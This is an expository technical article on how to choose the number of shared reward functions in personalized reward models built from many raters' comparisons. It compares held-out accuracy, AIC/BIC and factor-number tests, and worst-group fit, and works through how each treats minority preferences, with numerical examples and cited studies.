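# Choosing the rank of a shared reward basis for many raters: average fit, information criteria and worst-group fit

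## Background: many raters, one shared set of reward functions

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its answers. These people, called raters, compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers use the choices to fit a reward model, which is a function that gives higher scores to the answers raters prefer, and then train the language model on those scores. RLHF usually uses one reward function for all raters.

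Raters disagree, though, and newer methods give each rater a separate reward function. Learning each one from scratch would take far too much data per person, so these methods build every rater's function by mixing the same few reward functions in different proportions. These few functions form the shared reward basis, and the number of them is its rank, K.

A developer has to choose K, the number of shared reward functions. If K is too small, the basis cannot represent some raters' preferences, and if it is too large, a rater's few comparisons are not enough to estimate their mixture of the functions. One option is to choose the K that best predicts unseen comparisons on average across raters, though a good average can hide poor predictions for a small group. The developer could instead penalize the model for its size or consider how well it fits the raters it fits worst, and these approaches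 can lead to different ranks.

### From comparisons to a reward function

Nearly all of this work rests on the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. Write r(x, y) for the reward of answer y to prompt x. The probability that a rater prefers y to another answer y′ is then

```
σ( r(x, y) − r(x, y′) ),   where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))
```

Only the difference between the two scores matters (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025). If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of being chosen. The higher-scoring answer has a 73% chance if the difference is 1 and an 88% chance if it is 2. Fitting the model by maximum likelihood means finding the r that makes the raters' actual choices most probable. The model uses probabilities because people make mistakes, and Freedman (2026) notes in *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* that it captures one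 important feature of those mistakes: they are more common when the two answers are close in reward.

The choices depend only on differences in r, so they don't fully determine r. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that adding any function of the prompt alone to r doesn't change any preference probability. A shared reward function that depended only on the prompt would therefore take up a place in the basis without affecting those probabilities. The scale of the scores does affect them. Doubling all of a rater's scores raises a 73% preference to 88%, so larger scores describe a rater who chooses more consistently.

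One reward function implies one correct ranking of the answers to a prompt. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PAL*, object that the model must then treat every departure from that ranking as noise, even though many departures occur because people want different things. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, give the example of a subjective question where 51% of people prefer the first answer and 49% prefer the second. A developer with a single reward function can have the model always give the first answer, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or give each answer as often as people prefer it, which leaves everyone unhappy about half the time. A developer who knows which answer each person prefers can satisfy everyone.

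### One basis, many raters

The factorised model gives rater i the reward

```
r_i(x, y) = w_i · R(x, y) = w_i1 R_1(x, y) + … + w_iK R_K(x, y)
```

Here R_1 to R_K are the shared reward functions and w_i holds rater i's K weights. Three groups published versions of this model in March and April 2025: Barreto and colleagues; Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*; and Bose, Xiong and colleagues, in *LoRe* (low-rank reward modeling). A more recent restatement, *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026), gives conciseness and formality as examples of what a shared function might score. Nobody has to name such qualities in advance, because training finds the functions and the weights together from comparisons that carry an anonymous label for the rater.

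The word "rank" comes from linear algebra. Raters' rewards can be arranged in a table with one row per rater and one column per possible answer, where each cell holds that rater's reward for that answer. Under the factorised model, this table is the product of a table of weights and a table of shared rewards, and its matrix rank is at most K. Recommender systems have long used the same factorisation to predict a person's taste in films from a few ratings. Language models have too many possible answers for such a table, so Bose and colleagues replace its columns with a function. A frozen, already trained reward model turns each prompt and answer into 4,096 numbers, and a matrix with K rows turns those into K scores. Adding one function to the basis therefore adds 4,096 shared parameters and one weight per rater.

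For N raters, where rater i has supplied a set D_i of n_i comparisons, LoRe's training objective is

```
minimise over R and w_1, …, w_N:

   Σ_i (1/n_i) Σ_(x, y⁺, y⁻ in D_i) log(1 + exp(−w_i · [R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)]))
```

where y⁺ is the answer that the rater chose and y⁻ the one they rejected. The logarithm is the Bradley-Terry misfit for one comparison: close to zero when the model gives the chosen answer a much higher reward, and large when it has the order wrong. LoRe also requires the weights of each rater to be non-negative and to sum to one.

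The factor 1/n_i averages the misfit within each rater before summing over raters, so a person with 20 comparisons has as much influence on the basis as a person with 200. Most related methods omit it, which gives the person with 200 comparisons ten times the influence of the person with 20. Shenfeld and colleagues and Chen and colleagues sum over all comparisons, and Freedman's version of the LoRe objective is also a plain sum. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) also pool all comparisons and state that raters therefore contribute in proportion to their data.

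The difference can be substantial for a minority. If a group makes up 10% of raters but each member supplies half as many comparisons as everyone else, LoRe's objective gives the group 10% of the total weight, while a pooled likelihood gives it about 5%. Neither objective gives the group more than its share of raters. Averaging within raters therefore keeps people who answer few questions from losing weight, but it doesn't give a group extra weight for being small.

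Once the basis exists, the developer can add a new rater by freezing R and fitting only the K weights. This is ordinary logistic regression, which has no bad local solutions. Shenfeld and colleagues needed only 10 to 20 well-chosen questions per person, but so few are enough only if K stays small. Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many functions, and too much capacity in each, can turn into a separate reward model for each rater, with no shared features.

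### What the rank counts

The raters' rewards do not uniquely determine the individual functions in a basis. For example, if we replace the basis functions R_1 and R_2 with their sum and difference, a rater who had weights (3, 1) gets the same rewards with weights (2, 1), since 2(R_1 + R_2) + 1(R_1 − R_2) = 3R_1 + R_2. More generally, multiplying the K basis functions by any invertible K × K matrix and the weights by its inverse leaves every reward unchanged. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this freedom let the weights or functions grow very large during training without changing their product, so they added a penalty on large weights to keep training stable.

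Eldagla and colleagues point out that the comparisons determine the space that the functions span and each rater's reward within it. A change of coordinates can make a single function resemble a concept such as "politeness" to any degree without altering any prediction. So it makes little sense to search a fitted basis for "the minority's function", but one can ask whether the minority's rewards lie inside the span and, if not, how far outside it they fall. That distance is the reconstruction error, the part of a group's reward variation that the basis cannot express.

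The other complication is whether weights can be negative. LoRe and PAL keep the weights on the simplex, meaning non-negative and summing to one. Barreto and colleagues let weights take any value, so that two raters can share a function that one likes and the other dislikes. Their simulated raters follow this pattern, each liking or disliking each of 13 features of a text. Shenfeld and colleagues also allow negative weights, as do Eldagla and colleagues, and Freedman drops LoRe's restriction for the same reason.

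Restricting the weights can change how many basis functions are needed. Let v be a reward function that scores longer answers higher. With signed weights, K = 1 covers people who like long answers (weight +1), people who like short ones (−1) and people who don't care (0). With non-negative weights, no multiple of v favours short answers, so the basis needs a second function, −v. The pair {v, −v} then yields the same rewards as v alone does with signed weights. If the weights must also sum to one, the pair yields only the multiples of v between −1 and +1, but scaling v up during fitting can make up for that. Under this constraint, K = 1 gives every rater the same reward function, since each rater's single weight must equal one.

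Eldagla and colleagues simulated 60 raters who often disagreed about the same pair of answers. With one reward function, LoRe predicted 50.9% of held-out choices correctly, which is about chance, while their own signed model predicted 89.0%. With two reward functions, LoRe reached 88.8%.

In more dimensions, non-negative weights require fewer than twice as many functions as signed weights. They need at least K + 1 functions to reach every direction in a K-dimensional space, and K + 1 well-placed ones are enough (three arrows from the center of a triangle to its corners cover a plane). The same population can therefore have "rank 3" under one method and "rank 4" under another, even though both models can express the same reward functions. To compare methods, use the dimension of the space that the functions span, which is K when the weights are signed and no function is redundant.

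### Three datasets

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) contains 8,011 conversations that 1,500 participants from 75 countries had with 21 language models. Participants wrote their own prompts, many of them on values or controversial topics, and scored the answers from 1 to 100. Researchers convert these scores into comparisons, but the median participant supplied only 19. No two people judged the same pair of answers, so Shenfeld and colleagues had to add synthetic judgments before they could use the data.

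*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) presents a larger dataset, Community Alignment. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 raters in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, with a median of 67 per rater and at least ten raters on each of 2,582 prompts. Raters picked the best of four answers in each comparison. Most of the answers came from prompting a model for responses that represent diverse values, because ordinary sampling tends to produce four answers with the same outlook. Each choice among four gives three pairs, so there are more pairs than comparisons.

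*PersonalLLM* (Zollo, Siah and colleagues, 2024) combines simulated raters with 10,402 real prompts, each with eight real answers. It scores every answer with ten existing reward models and defines each rater as a random weighted average of the ten scores. The true rank of the raters' reward functions therefore cannot exceed ten. This makes the dataset useful for checking whether a method recovers a basis, but it provides no evidence about how many dimensions human preferences have.

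### A worked example

A small example with invented numbers shows how the choice of K can depend on which raters one considers. It uses squared error instead of the Bradley-Terry misfit so that the arithmetic can be done by hand.

Suppose three reward functions vary independently across answers, each with variance 1. Nine in ten raters form a majority, with weights of ±2 on the first function, ±1 on the second and 0 on the third. The rest form a minority, with weights of ±1 on the first function, 0 on the second and ±2 on the third. The signs are random. Averaging the squared weights within each group gives second moments of diag(4, 1, 0) for the majority and diag(1, 0, 4) for the minority, where "diag" denotes a matrix with those entries on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The diagonal entries sum to 5 for each group, so the two groups care equally strongly, but about partly different things.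 Only the minority gives weight to the third function, which is therefore called the minority direction.

We now fit one basis to all raters. If every rater supplies the same number of comparisons, averaging within raters gives the same result as pooling comparisons. The pooled second moments are then 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 1 = 3.7 for the first function, 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for the second and 0.1 × 4 = 0.4 for the third. Under squared error, the best basis of rank K keeps the K directions with the largest pooled moments, which is principal component analysis (PCA). A group's reconstruction error is the sum of its own second moments in the directions left out.

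| Rank K | Functions in the basis | Majority error | Minority error | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 1 | first | 1 | 4 | 1.3 |
| 2 | first and second | 0 | 4 | 0.4 |
| 3 | all three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At rank 2, the basis explains 4.6 of the 5 units of variation in the population (92%), but only 1 of the minority's 5 units (20%). When two answers differ only on the third function, by one unit, a minority rater prefers one of them 88% of the time, while the rank-2 model predicts 50%.

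Three rules for choosing K compete over a table like this one:

- Held-out average fit: choose the K with the best likelihood or accuracy, averaged over all comparisons or all raters, on data that played no part in training.
- Information criteria: choose the K with the smallest sum of training misfit and a penalty for the number of parameters, as in AIC and BIC.
- Worst-group fit: choose the K at which the group with the largest error has the smallest error.

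With unlimited data and no penalty, all three lead to rank 3, because the last row of the table is zero throughout. They part once added functions cost something. Suppose that noise in the estimates adds 0.5 to every rater's held-out error for each function in the basis, and that the information criterion carries a penalty of 1 per function. (A penalty heavier than the true cost of estimation is quite possible with BIC, whose charge per parameter grows with the logarithm of the sample size.)

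| Rule | K = 1 | K = 2 | K = 3 | Chosen rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out average error | 1.8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 2 |
| Information criterion | 2.3 | 2.4 | 3.0 | 1 |
| Worst-group error | 4.5 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 3 |

The added error and the penalty per function are invented too, but the pattern doesn't depend on their exact values. Held-out average fit selects rank 2 if the noise from each function adds between 0.4 and 0.9 units of error, the information criterion selects rank 1 for any penalty between 0.9 and 3.7, and worst-group fit selects rank 3 as long as the added error stays below about 1.7. Going from rank 1 to rank 2 makes the fit worse for the minority, because it adds noise from an extra weight on a function that only the majority uses. The third function removes 4 units of error for each minority member. Since they are one rater in ten, this lowers the average error by only 0.4, less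 than the 0.5 that the function's noise adds.

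## Choosing the rank by held-out average fit

To choose K by held-out average fit, a developer can score the model fitted at each K by accuracy or log loss. Accuracy is the share of held-out comparisons in which the chosen answer gets the higher reward. Log loss is the Bradley-Terry misfit from the training objective, computed on the held-out comparisons.

The rule measures how well a reward model predicts which answers raters will prefer, which is what people build reward models to do. The developer doesn't need to know which groups the raters belong to, or whether the important divisions follow age, country or something nobody recorded. The rule also doesn't require an estimate of the noise level or a count of the model's parameters, which is hard to define when many different sets of functions and weights produce the same rewards.

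Held-out fit also guards against memorisation. A larger K never fits the training data worse, provided the fitting finds the optimum, because the model can give the extra functions zero weight. When Eldagla and colleagues fitted LoRe to 200 raters from Community Alignment, it predicted 99.5% of the training comparisons but only 61% of the held-out ones, fewer than the 64% that the pretrained reward model predicted without any fitting. With enough data, held-out accuracy can also indicate the right rank. In simulations where Chen and colleagues knew the true number of prototypes (PAL's counterpart to basis functions), PAL recovered that number more accurately when given more comparisons per rater.

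### How published systems set the rank

Bose and colleagues chose LoRe's rank by cross-validation from a list of values between 2 and 50, and ran the same kind of search for their PAL baseline. The list did not include K = 1, but they tested a single shared reward function as a separate baseline.

In the PAL paper, Chen and colleagues also describe K as a setting to control by cross-validation, since more varied preferences need more prototypes. Their main text experiment used K = 2 on a dataset of Reddit post summaries, with labels based on length so that a majority of raters prefer the longer summary and a minority prefer the shorter one. The dataset's makers built in these two groups, so the experiment provides little evidence about choosing K when the number of groups is unknown.

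Shenfeld and colleagues tested the effect of K directly. Because the reward in their method, PReF (Personalization via Reward Factorization), is a product of two unknowns, training can end in many different local optima. PReF reduces this problem by starting from a singular value decomposition (SVD), which splits a table into a sum of simple patterns ordered by strength. The procedure has four steps:

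1. Arrange the observed choices in a table with one row per rater and one column per pair of answers, and treat it as a noisy version of the raters' preference probabilities.
2. Keep the K strongest patterns. Each supplies a starting weight for every rater and a starting score for every pair.
3. Train a neural network to reproduce those scores from the text of the prompts and answers.
4. Adjust the network and the weights together by maximum likelihood, with a penalty on large weights.

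Without the SVD start, results varied much more across ten random seeds, especially for new raters. But the SVD start may put minorities at a disadvantage, because the strongest patterns in a pooled table tend to be those that many raters share. At a small K, training may therefore begin without the minority direction. The fourth step can still add it, but only if it improves the pooled likelihood more than the direction it replaces.

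On PRISM, the researchers varied K, using 40 comparisons to fit each new rater's weights. Predictions improved until K reached about six, and only slightly after that. The strengths of the patterns in the training table levelled off at about the same point, so the researchers suggest that developers could choose K from where those strengths level off and search less. They used six functions on PRISM and eight on a smaller dataset with simulated raters. The PRISM judgments in this test were also simulated. GPT-4o judged each pair of answers in the role of 50 participants, using their survey profiles. The result may therefore reflect how GPT-4o simulates differences between people as much as the real differences.

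Stopping where the curve flattens is also stricter than taking the K with the best score, because it leaves out functions that still improve the average a little. These can easily include a function that helps only a small group.

### What to hold out

The simplest split sets aside individual comparisons at random. It is also the easiest to get wrong, because the same answer can appear in several comparisons. Eldagla and colleagues point out that a trained model can then memorise which answer wins for a given prompt and use that on the test set, an advantage an untrained baseline doesn't have.

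In Community Alignment, each four-way choice yields three pairs, all of which contain the chosen answer. If a developer draws a fifth of all pairs at random for testing, about 96% of the test pairs will share their winning answer with at least one training pair from the same choice (1 − 0.2² = 0.96). This leakage probably favours a larger K, because memorising individual answers takes capacity.

Chen and colleagues found that overlap between training and test data raised held-out accuracy on Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of people's choices between generated images. About 58% of the test comparisons in its second version also appear in the first version's training or validation data. A PAL model trained on the first version scored 79.3% on the overlapping comparisons and 70.0% on the rest. A PAL model trained on the second version's training set scored 68.7% on the overlapping comparisons, so they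 were not easier in themselves.

Developers can avoid the leak by holding out whole prompts or whole conversation turns. Eldagla and colleagues held out turns in the real data, using 20% for validation and 20% for testing. In their simulation, where every rater judged the same answers, they held out whole prompts. When raters judge the same answers, the developer has to hold out a prompt for all of them, or one rater's training data will contain another's test answers.

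The developer can also hold out whole raters, learning the basis without them, then fitting their weights on a few of their comparisons and testing on the rest.

| What the developer holds out | What the score tests | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Single comparisons | Known raters, on answers that may also be in the training data | The model can memorise answers |
| Whole prompts or turns | Known raters, on new answers | No test on new raters |
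| Whole raters, except a few comparisons for fitting weights | New raters | The best K depends on how many comparisons the developer keeps for the weights |

A model can predict the choices of raters in its training data much better than those of new raters. On the Reddit summaries, Chen and colleagues report that a personalised version of direct preference optimization predicted 91% of choices by known raters but only 55% by new ones, while PAL scored 93% and 92%. A developer who expects new users should therefore choose K by testing on new raters, with a realistic number of comparisons for fitting each rater's weights. That number can be very small, and in Bose and colleagues' PRISM experiment it averaged less than four.

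No way of splitting the data protects against a flaw that runs through the whole dataset. Eldagla and colleagues found that LoRe's released code stored each chosen answer as plain text but each rejected answer as a list, so only the rejected answers had brackets and quotation marks around them. The model could pick the winner from the punctuation, in held-out data as well as in training data. Correcting the format lowered held-out accuracy from about 98% to about 59%. The flaw had also made every function in the basis converge on the direction that encoded the punctuation. Cross-validation on such data would not show how many functions the raters' preferences need.

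### Leaving out raters and answers together

Statisticians have studied the same problem for tables of numbers. An older method fits one SVD with a row deleted and another with a column deleted, then combines the two fits to predict the entry where the row and column cross. Its prediction error usually keeps falling as K grows, so it rarely selects a sensible rank. Owen and Perry (2009), in *Bi-cross-validation of the SVD and the nonnegative matrix factorization*, tested it on simulated tables with ten true patterns, and it consistently chose a rank near 20, the largest they allowed.

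They recommend leaving out a block of rows and a block of columns at the same time. With raters as rows and answers as columns, this divides the table into four parts:

```
                      answers left out    answers kept
raters left out              A                 B
raters kept                  C                 D

prediction of A at rank K:   B · (D_K)⁺ · C
```

D_K is the best rank-K approximation of D, and ⁺ marks the pseudo-inverse, which extends the inverse to matrices that have none. If both the whole table and D have rank K, the prediction is exact. In a two-by-two table of rank 1, the prediction reduces to A = B × C / D. If one rater scores the second answer 6, and another scores the first answer 2 and the second 4, the prediction for the first rater's missing score is 6 × 2 / 4 = 3.

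PReF's data split has the same layout. Shenfeld and colleagues train on known raters and known prompts (D), validate on known raters and new prompts (C), fit new raters' weights on the known prompts (B), and test on new raters and new prompts (A). But PReF doesn't need C to make its predictions, because its network can score a new answer from the text.

The size of the left-out blocks affects which rank is chosen. Owen and Perry simulated tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns and compared the chosen ranks with the rank that best recovered the true signal. Leaving out half the rows and half the columns gave the best rank in all 60 cases. Leaving out a fifth of each sometimes gave a rank that was too high, and leaving out four-fifths sometimes gave one that was too low.

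In one of these settings the signal had 50 equally strong patterns, but the best rank was zero because each pattern was so weak that estimating it added more error than it removed. Owen and Wang (2015), in *Bi-cross-validation for factor analysis*, extended the method and also simulated patterns that were strong enough to detect but too weak to improve the estimate. A minority direction could easily be of this kind, so cross-validation can work as intended and still leave out a real difference between raters.

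Small groups face another problem. Owen and Perry note that the method can miss a pattern confined to a few rows if those rows are all left out together, and that it may choose too low a rank when the data contain many small, tight clusters. They consider this useful protection against noise when the pattern is a single odd entry or row. For other cases, they suggest first multiplying the table on both sides by random rotation matrices, which spreads each pattern over all rows and columns. Leaving out a few rows then no longer removes the minority's pattern, but the pattern is no stronger than before and may still be too weak to lower the average error.

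The rotation also needs a complete table, since each new entry mixes all the old ones. Most entries in rater data are missing. Even with simulated judgments included, Shenfeld and colleagues had only about 3% of the possible entries for PRISM. Holding out raters and prompts together, as they did, is the more practical way to apply the idea to a reward basis.

### How far a small group can move the average

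Suppose a group makes up a share π of the evaluation data, and one more function raises its accuracy by Δ. If everyone else's accuracy falls by ε because the function adds noise to their estimates, the average changes by

```
πΔ − (1 − π)ε
```

If an added reward function raises accuracy by Δ for a group that makes up a share π of raters, and the others lose nothing, average accuracy rises by πΔ. A gain of 10 percentage points for a 5% group therefore raises the average by 0.5 points. A loss of 0.53 points for each of the other 95% cancels that gain, and the rule then rejects the function, even though each member of the small group gains about 19 times as much as anyone else loses.

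The result is similar for log loss. Suppose the model does no better than a coin toss for a group that makes up 10% of the population, and an added function raises its accuracy there to 70%. If the model's probabilities are calibrated (events it gives a 70% chance happen 70% of the time), the group's log loss starts at ln 2 = 0.693 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. If the new model predicts every comparison with 70% confidence, the group's loss falls to 0.611, which improves the population average by about 0.008 nats. If confidence varies between comparisons, the same accuracy can improve the average by more, up to 0.028 nats when the model predicts 40% of the group's comparisons with certainty and gives even odds on the rest.

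These changes can be smaller than the differences between training runs. While tuning their model, Eldagla and colleagues found that the settings they wanted to compare differed by about 0.1 points in validation accuracy, while the random starting point alone moved it by about 3 points in either direction. Noise of that size would hide the 0.5-point gain from the first example and could hide the 2-point gain in average accuracy from the second.

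The noise can be much smaller, however. In a later test by the same researchers, with 941 raters and the tuned settings, accuracy varied by at most 0.06 points across random starts and by about 0.2 points across splits of the data, so a gain of 0.5 points would be noticeable. The 3-point figure is a good reason to check for noise, but it doesn't show that average fit is always too noisy to detect a small group's gain.

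A defender of the rule can reduce the noise further:

- **Paired starts.** Eldagla and colleagues gave every setting the same starting point before comparing them. Across ranks, a developer could start the larger model from the same K functions plus one new one, and repeat this over several seeds.
- **More validation data.** Suppose the models with K and K + 1 functions disagree on 10% of comparisons. With 9,000 independent test comparisons, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.33 points (the square root of 0.10/9,000), so a 0.5-point gain is hard to distinguish from chance. About 16,000 comparisons bring the standard error down to 0.25 points, half the size of the gain. If the group were half as large and the models still disagreed as often, the same precision relative to the gain would take about 64,000.
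- **Averaging within raters first.** As in LoRe's training objective, this gives every rater the same influence on the score.

The first two measures make the estimate of πΔ more precise without changing its size. The third changes π from the group's share of comparisons to its share of raters, but a group with 5% of the raters still gets 5% of the weight in the average.

If the evaluation had no noise, the developer would keep the function whenever πΔ exceeded the average drop in accuracy it caused for the others. If that drop were 0.5 points, a 5% group would need to gain more than 10 points. A 1% group would need to gain more than 50, which is the whole difference between coin-tossing and perfect prediction. If the added function caused no drop for the others, the rule would keep it for a group of any size. The rule's treatment of minorities therefore depends heavily on how far data and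 regularisation reduce that drop.

### Minority tastes in recommender systems

Collaborative filtering, which predicts one person's tastes from other people's ratings, can miss a minority's tastes when the rank stays too low. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) study a population in which a majority likes only popular items and a minority likes only niche ones. The system has some of the ratings and fills in the rest with the lowest-rank table that fits the ones it has. If those include none of the minority's positive ratings of niche items, the table gives every niche item a score of zero for everyone. In one of their examples, this happens when just 2 of 100 ratings are missing.

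A low rank can hide the minority's tastes even when the ratings are complete. Fedorova and colleagues also model a system that adds patterns in order of strength and stops when the next one falls below a fixed limit. They prove that if the majority's weakest pattern is stronger than the minority's strongest, and the limit lies between them, the system stops at exactly the majority's rank. Because the two groups like entirely different items, the resulting table contains nothing about what the minority likes.

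Group size affects this stopping rule in the same way it affects cross-validation. When each member of a group cares equally strongly about a pattern, the pattern's squared strength is proportional to the number of members. In the worked example from the background section, the three functions had average squared strengths of 3.7, 0.9 and 0.4 per rater. A system with a limit between 0.4 and 0.9 keeps two functions, the number the majority uses, and drops the one that only the minority needs.

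Popularity can have a similar effect on items. *When Collaborative Filtering is not Collaborative* (2023) reports that the leading components of PCA lack information about less popular items and specialise in individual popular items instead of capturing similarities between items. Differences in popularity alone cause these problems, so a developer can find them without labels for groups of people.

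Some details of these results don't carry over to reward models. A recommender that uses only ratings has no information about an item nobody has rated, while a reward model can score a new answer from its text. The minority also does better if its preferences overlap with the majority's, because some of the majority's functions then also fit the minority. The effect of dropping weak patterns still applies, since a basis with too few functions can't express a minority direction, however well the model represents the text.

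Fedorova and colleagues also tested a recommender built on a language model, using reading histories from the website Goodreads. When trained on the real histories, it mostly recommended popular books to people with niche tastes. The researchers then altered the training data so that 80% of the mainstream readers appeared to have read some of the niche books and authors. Recommendations for the targeted niche readers improved significantly, but a developer comparing the two models on overall accuracy alone would have seen little difference.

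## Choosing the rank by information criteria and factor-number tests

An information criterion penalises the number of parameters instead of testing the model on held-out data, so the developer can use every comparison for fitting. This helps with datasets such as PRISM, where most raters supplied few comparisons and holding any out makes their weights harder to estimate.

The rule is also easy to reproduce, because two developers who fit the same models to the same data get the same scores without agreeing on how to split the data. Statisticians have proved that, under some conditions, the chosen rank converges on the true one as data accumulate.

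Chen and Li (2020), in *Determining the Number of Factors in High-dimensional Generalised Latent Factor Models*, applied their criterion to 824 women's answers to 79 yes-or-no questions from a personality questionnaire designed to measure three traits. The criterion selected the expected three factors (a factor is the counterpart of a shared reward function). A fourth would have lowered the misfit by about 2,660 points but raised the penalty by 3,600. An earlier cross-validation of the same data had also found three.

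### AIC and BIC for a shared basis

*A Bayesian information criterion for singular models* (Drton and Plummer, 2013) explains that the two best-known criteria have different aims. The Akaike information criterion (AIC) estimates how well the fitted model would predict new data, so it can substitute for held-out average log loss, and it dilutes a small group's gain just as that average does. The Bayesian information criterion (BIC) approximates the probability of the data under each rank, averaged over a prior distribution on the parameters.

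Both need a parameter count. With D embedding numbers per answer and N raters, a basis of K functions has KD coefficients and NK rater weights. K² of these are redundant, because the rewards determine the functions and weights only up to an invertible K × K matrix. The criteria are then

```
d(K)   = K(D + N) − K²
AIC(K) = −ℓ(K) + d(K)
BIC(K) = −ℓ(K) + ½ d(K) ln n
```

where ℓ(K) is the highest log-likelihood at rank K and n is the number of comparisons. (Many textbooks double both scores, which doesn't affect the choice.) The sum-to-one constraint that Bose and colleagues place on the weights lowers the total count by N − K but hardly changes the cost of one more function.

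*Estimation of the number of principal components in high-dimensional multivariate extremes* (2025) notes that when the number of variables is fixed and the sample size n grows, BIC typically finds the true number of components, while AIC may not. Nguyen and Hirose (2026) prove the result for BIC in factor analysis in *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection*. Once a model has the true number of factors, adding more raises the log-likelihood by at most a multiple of ln ln n. BIC's penalty per parameter grows like ln n and eventually exceeds that gain, while AIC's stays constant.

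Their theorem also covers models that are only approximately right, under added conditions. BIC then finds the smallest number of factors that gives the best available approximation. But the theorem applies to a fixed panel of raters who each judge more and more answers, while developers usually have many raters with few comparisons each.

### What one more function costs

Suppose 200 raters supply 225 comparisons each, 45,000 in all, and each answer is embedded as 4,096 numbers, as in LoRe. Going from one reward function to two adds 4,293 parameters. Predicting one rater's choices perfectly instead of at chance raises the log-likelihood by 225 × ln 2, or about 156 nats.

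| Criterion | Penalty for the second function | Raters who must go from chance to perfect prediction to offset it |
|---|---|---|
| AIC | about 4,300 nats | 28 of 200 (14%) |
| BIC | about 23,000 nats | 148 of 200 (74%) |

A minority of 20 raters, 10% of the total, can contribute at most about 3,100 nats, so neither criterion would accept the function based on the minority's choices alone. Using the 200 raters as the sample size, instead of the 45,000 comparisons, would lower the BIC penalty to about 11,400 nats, still more than three times the minority's maximum contribution.

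The penalty is also high for functions that serve a majority. If a function raised accuracy from chance to 70% for all 200 raters, with the same confidence in every prediction, the log-likelihood would improve by about 3,700 nats and AIC would still reject it. Most of the penalty comes from the function's 4,096 coefficients, and that number is the same whether the function serves twenty people or everyone.

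A gain in training likelihood is also weak evidence here. A linear function with 4,096 free coefficients can almost always fit 4,500 comparisons perfectly, even if the choices were random. It could do the same for the 7,875 comparisons from 35 raters, which would raise the log-likelihood by up to 5,500 nats if the first function gave each of their choices a probability of one half. That gain exceeds AIC's penalty, so AIC could reject a real minority direction and accept a function that fits noise. A developer therefore has to restrict the coefficients before either criterion is of much use.

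### Ridge penalties and effective parameters

A ridge penalty, which adds a multiple of the squared coefficients to the misfit, is the usual restriction. The coefficients are then no longer free, and counting each as a full parameter overstates the model's flexibility. Statisticians use the effective degrees of freedom instead:

```
d_eff = Σ_j h_j / (h_j + λ)
```

Here λ is the penalty strength and h_j measures how sharply the log-likelihood curves along direction j. A direction counts as almost one parameter when the data are informative about it, and as almost none when the penalty holds it near zero.

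If answers differ mainly along a few hundred embedding directions, one more function might add 500 effective parameters, including the rater weights. The AIC penalty would fall to 500 nats and the BIC penalty to about 2,700. Again assuming equal confidence throughout, AIC would accept a function for the 10% group once it predicted about 73% of the group's choices, while BIC would require about 98%.

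The result now depends on λ, which developers usually choose by cross-validation, so the method no longer avoids held-out data altogether. The ridge penalty also shrinks a minority's function more, because only the raters who use a function supply information about it and h_j is therefore small for a small group.

Econometricians have tried building shrinkage into the criterion. *Simpler Proofs for Approximate Factor Models of Large Dimensions* (2020) describes a version that shrinks the strength of every factor and so gives a more conservative count. The researcher doesn't have to decide whether a small singular value comes from noise or from a weak factor, but someone looking for minority preferences needs to make that distinction.

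### Tests for the number of factors

The number of parameters in a factorised model grows with both the rows and the columns of the table. Bai and Ng (2002), in *Determining the Number of Factors in Approximate Factor Models*, showed that the penalty must therefore depend on both dimensions. For a complete table of scores from N raters on T answers, one of their criteria is

```
IC(K) = ln V(K) + K · (N + T)/(N T) · ln( min(N, T) )
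```

V(K) is the average squared error after fitting K factors. The K with the lowest score provably converges to the true number of factors as N and T both grow, provided the penalty per factor shrinks to zero more slowly than 1/min(N, T).

They compared this criterion with versions of AIC and BIC that use the parameter count K(N + T − K), which has the same form as the count for a reward basis. In simulations with five true factors, 100 series and 60 time periods, their criterion gave an average of 4.94 factors. The BIC version gave 3.50 and the AIC version 7.87, close to the maximum of eight. The five factors were equally strong, so BIC can underestimate the rank even when no group is small.

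Chen and Li designed their criterion for tables that, like rater data, contain choices instead of numerical scores and have many gaps. For N people, J questions and n observed answers, it is

```
JIC(K) = −2 ℓ(K) + K · M · ln(n / M),   where M = max(N, J)
```

For the 200 raters above, with pairs of answers as the questions, the penalty depends heavily on whether raters judge the same pairs. If all of them judge the same 225 pairs, one more function increases the penalty by about 600 nats on the scale of the log-likelihood. If predictions for the 10% group start at chance, fitting that group better could raise the log-likelihood by more than this. If the 45,000 comparisons are instead spread over 7,500 pairs, so that each rater judges 3% of them, the increase in the penalty is about 6,700 nats, more than twice the most that the group can add to the log-likelihood.

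Chen and Li also simulated data in which one of three factors had 16% of the variance of the others. A full-strength factor that only 16% of people use would have the same variance, averaged over everyone. With 500 people, 100 questions and half the answers missing at random, their criterion missed the weak factor in 98 of 100 simulations. It missed the factor in 10 when no answers were missing, and in 3 when half were missing but there were twice as many people and questions. But with 100 people, 100 questions and half the answers missing, it chose too many factors every time.

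Two other tests directly use the eigenvalues of the table's covariance matrix, which measure the strength of each pattern. The eigenvalue-ratio test divides each eigenvalue by the next and takes the position of the largest ratio as the rank. *High-Dimensional Spatial Arbitrage Pricing Theory with Heterogeneous Interactions* (2025) still presents it, alongside Bai and Ng's criteria, as widely used. In the example from the background section, the eigenvalues were 3.7, 0.9 and 0.4. If the next one, from noise, were 0.1, the ratios would be 4.1, 2.3 and 4.0, and the test would give rank 1.

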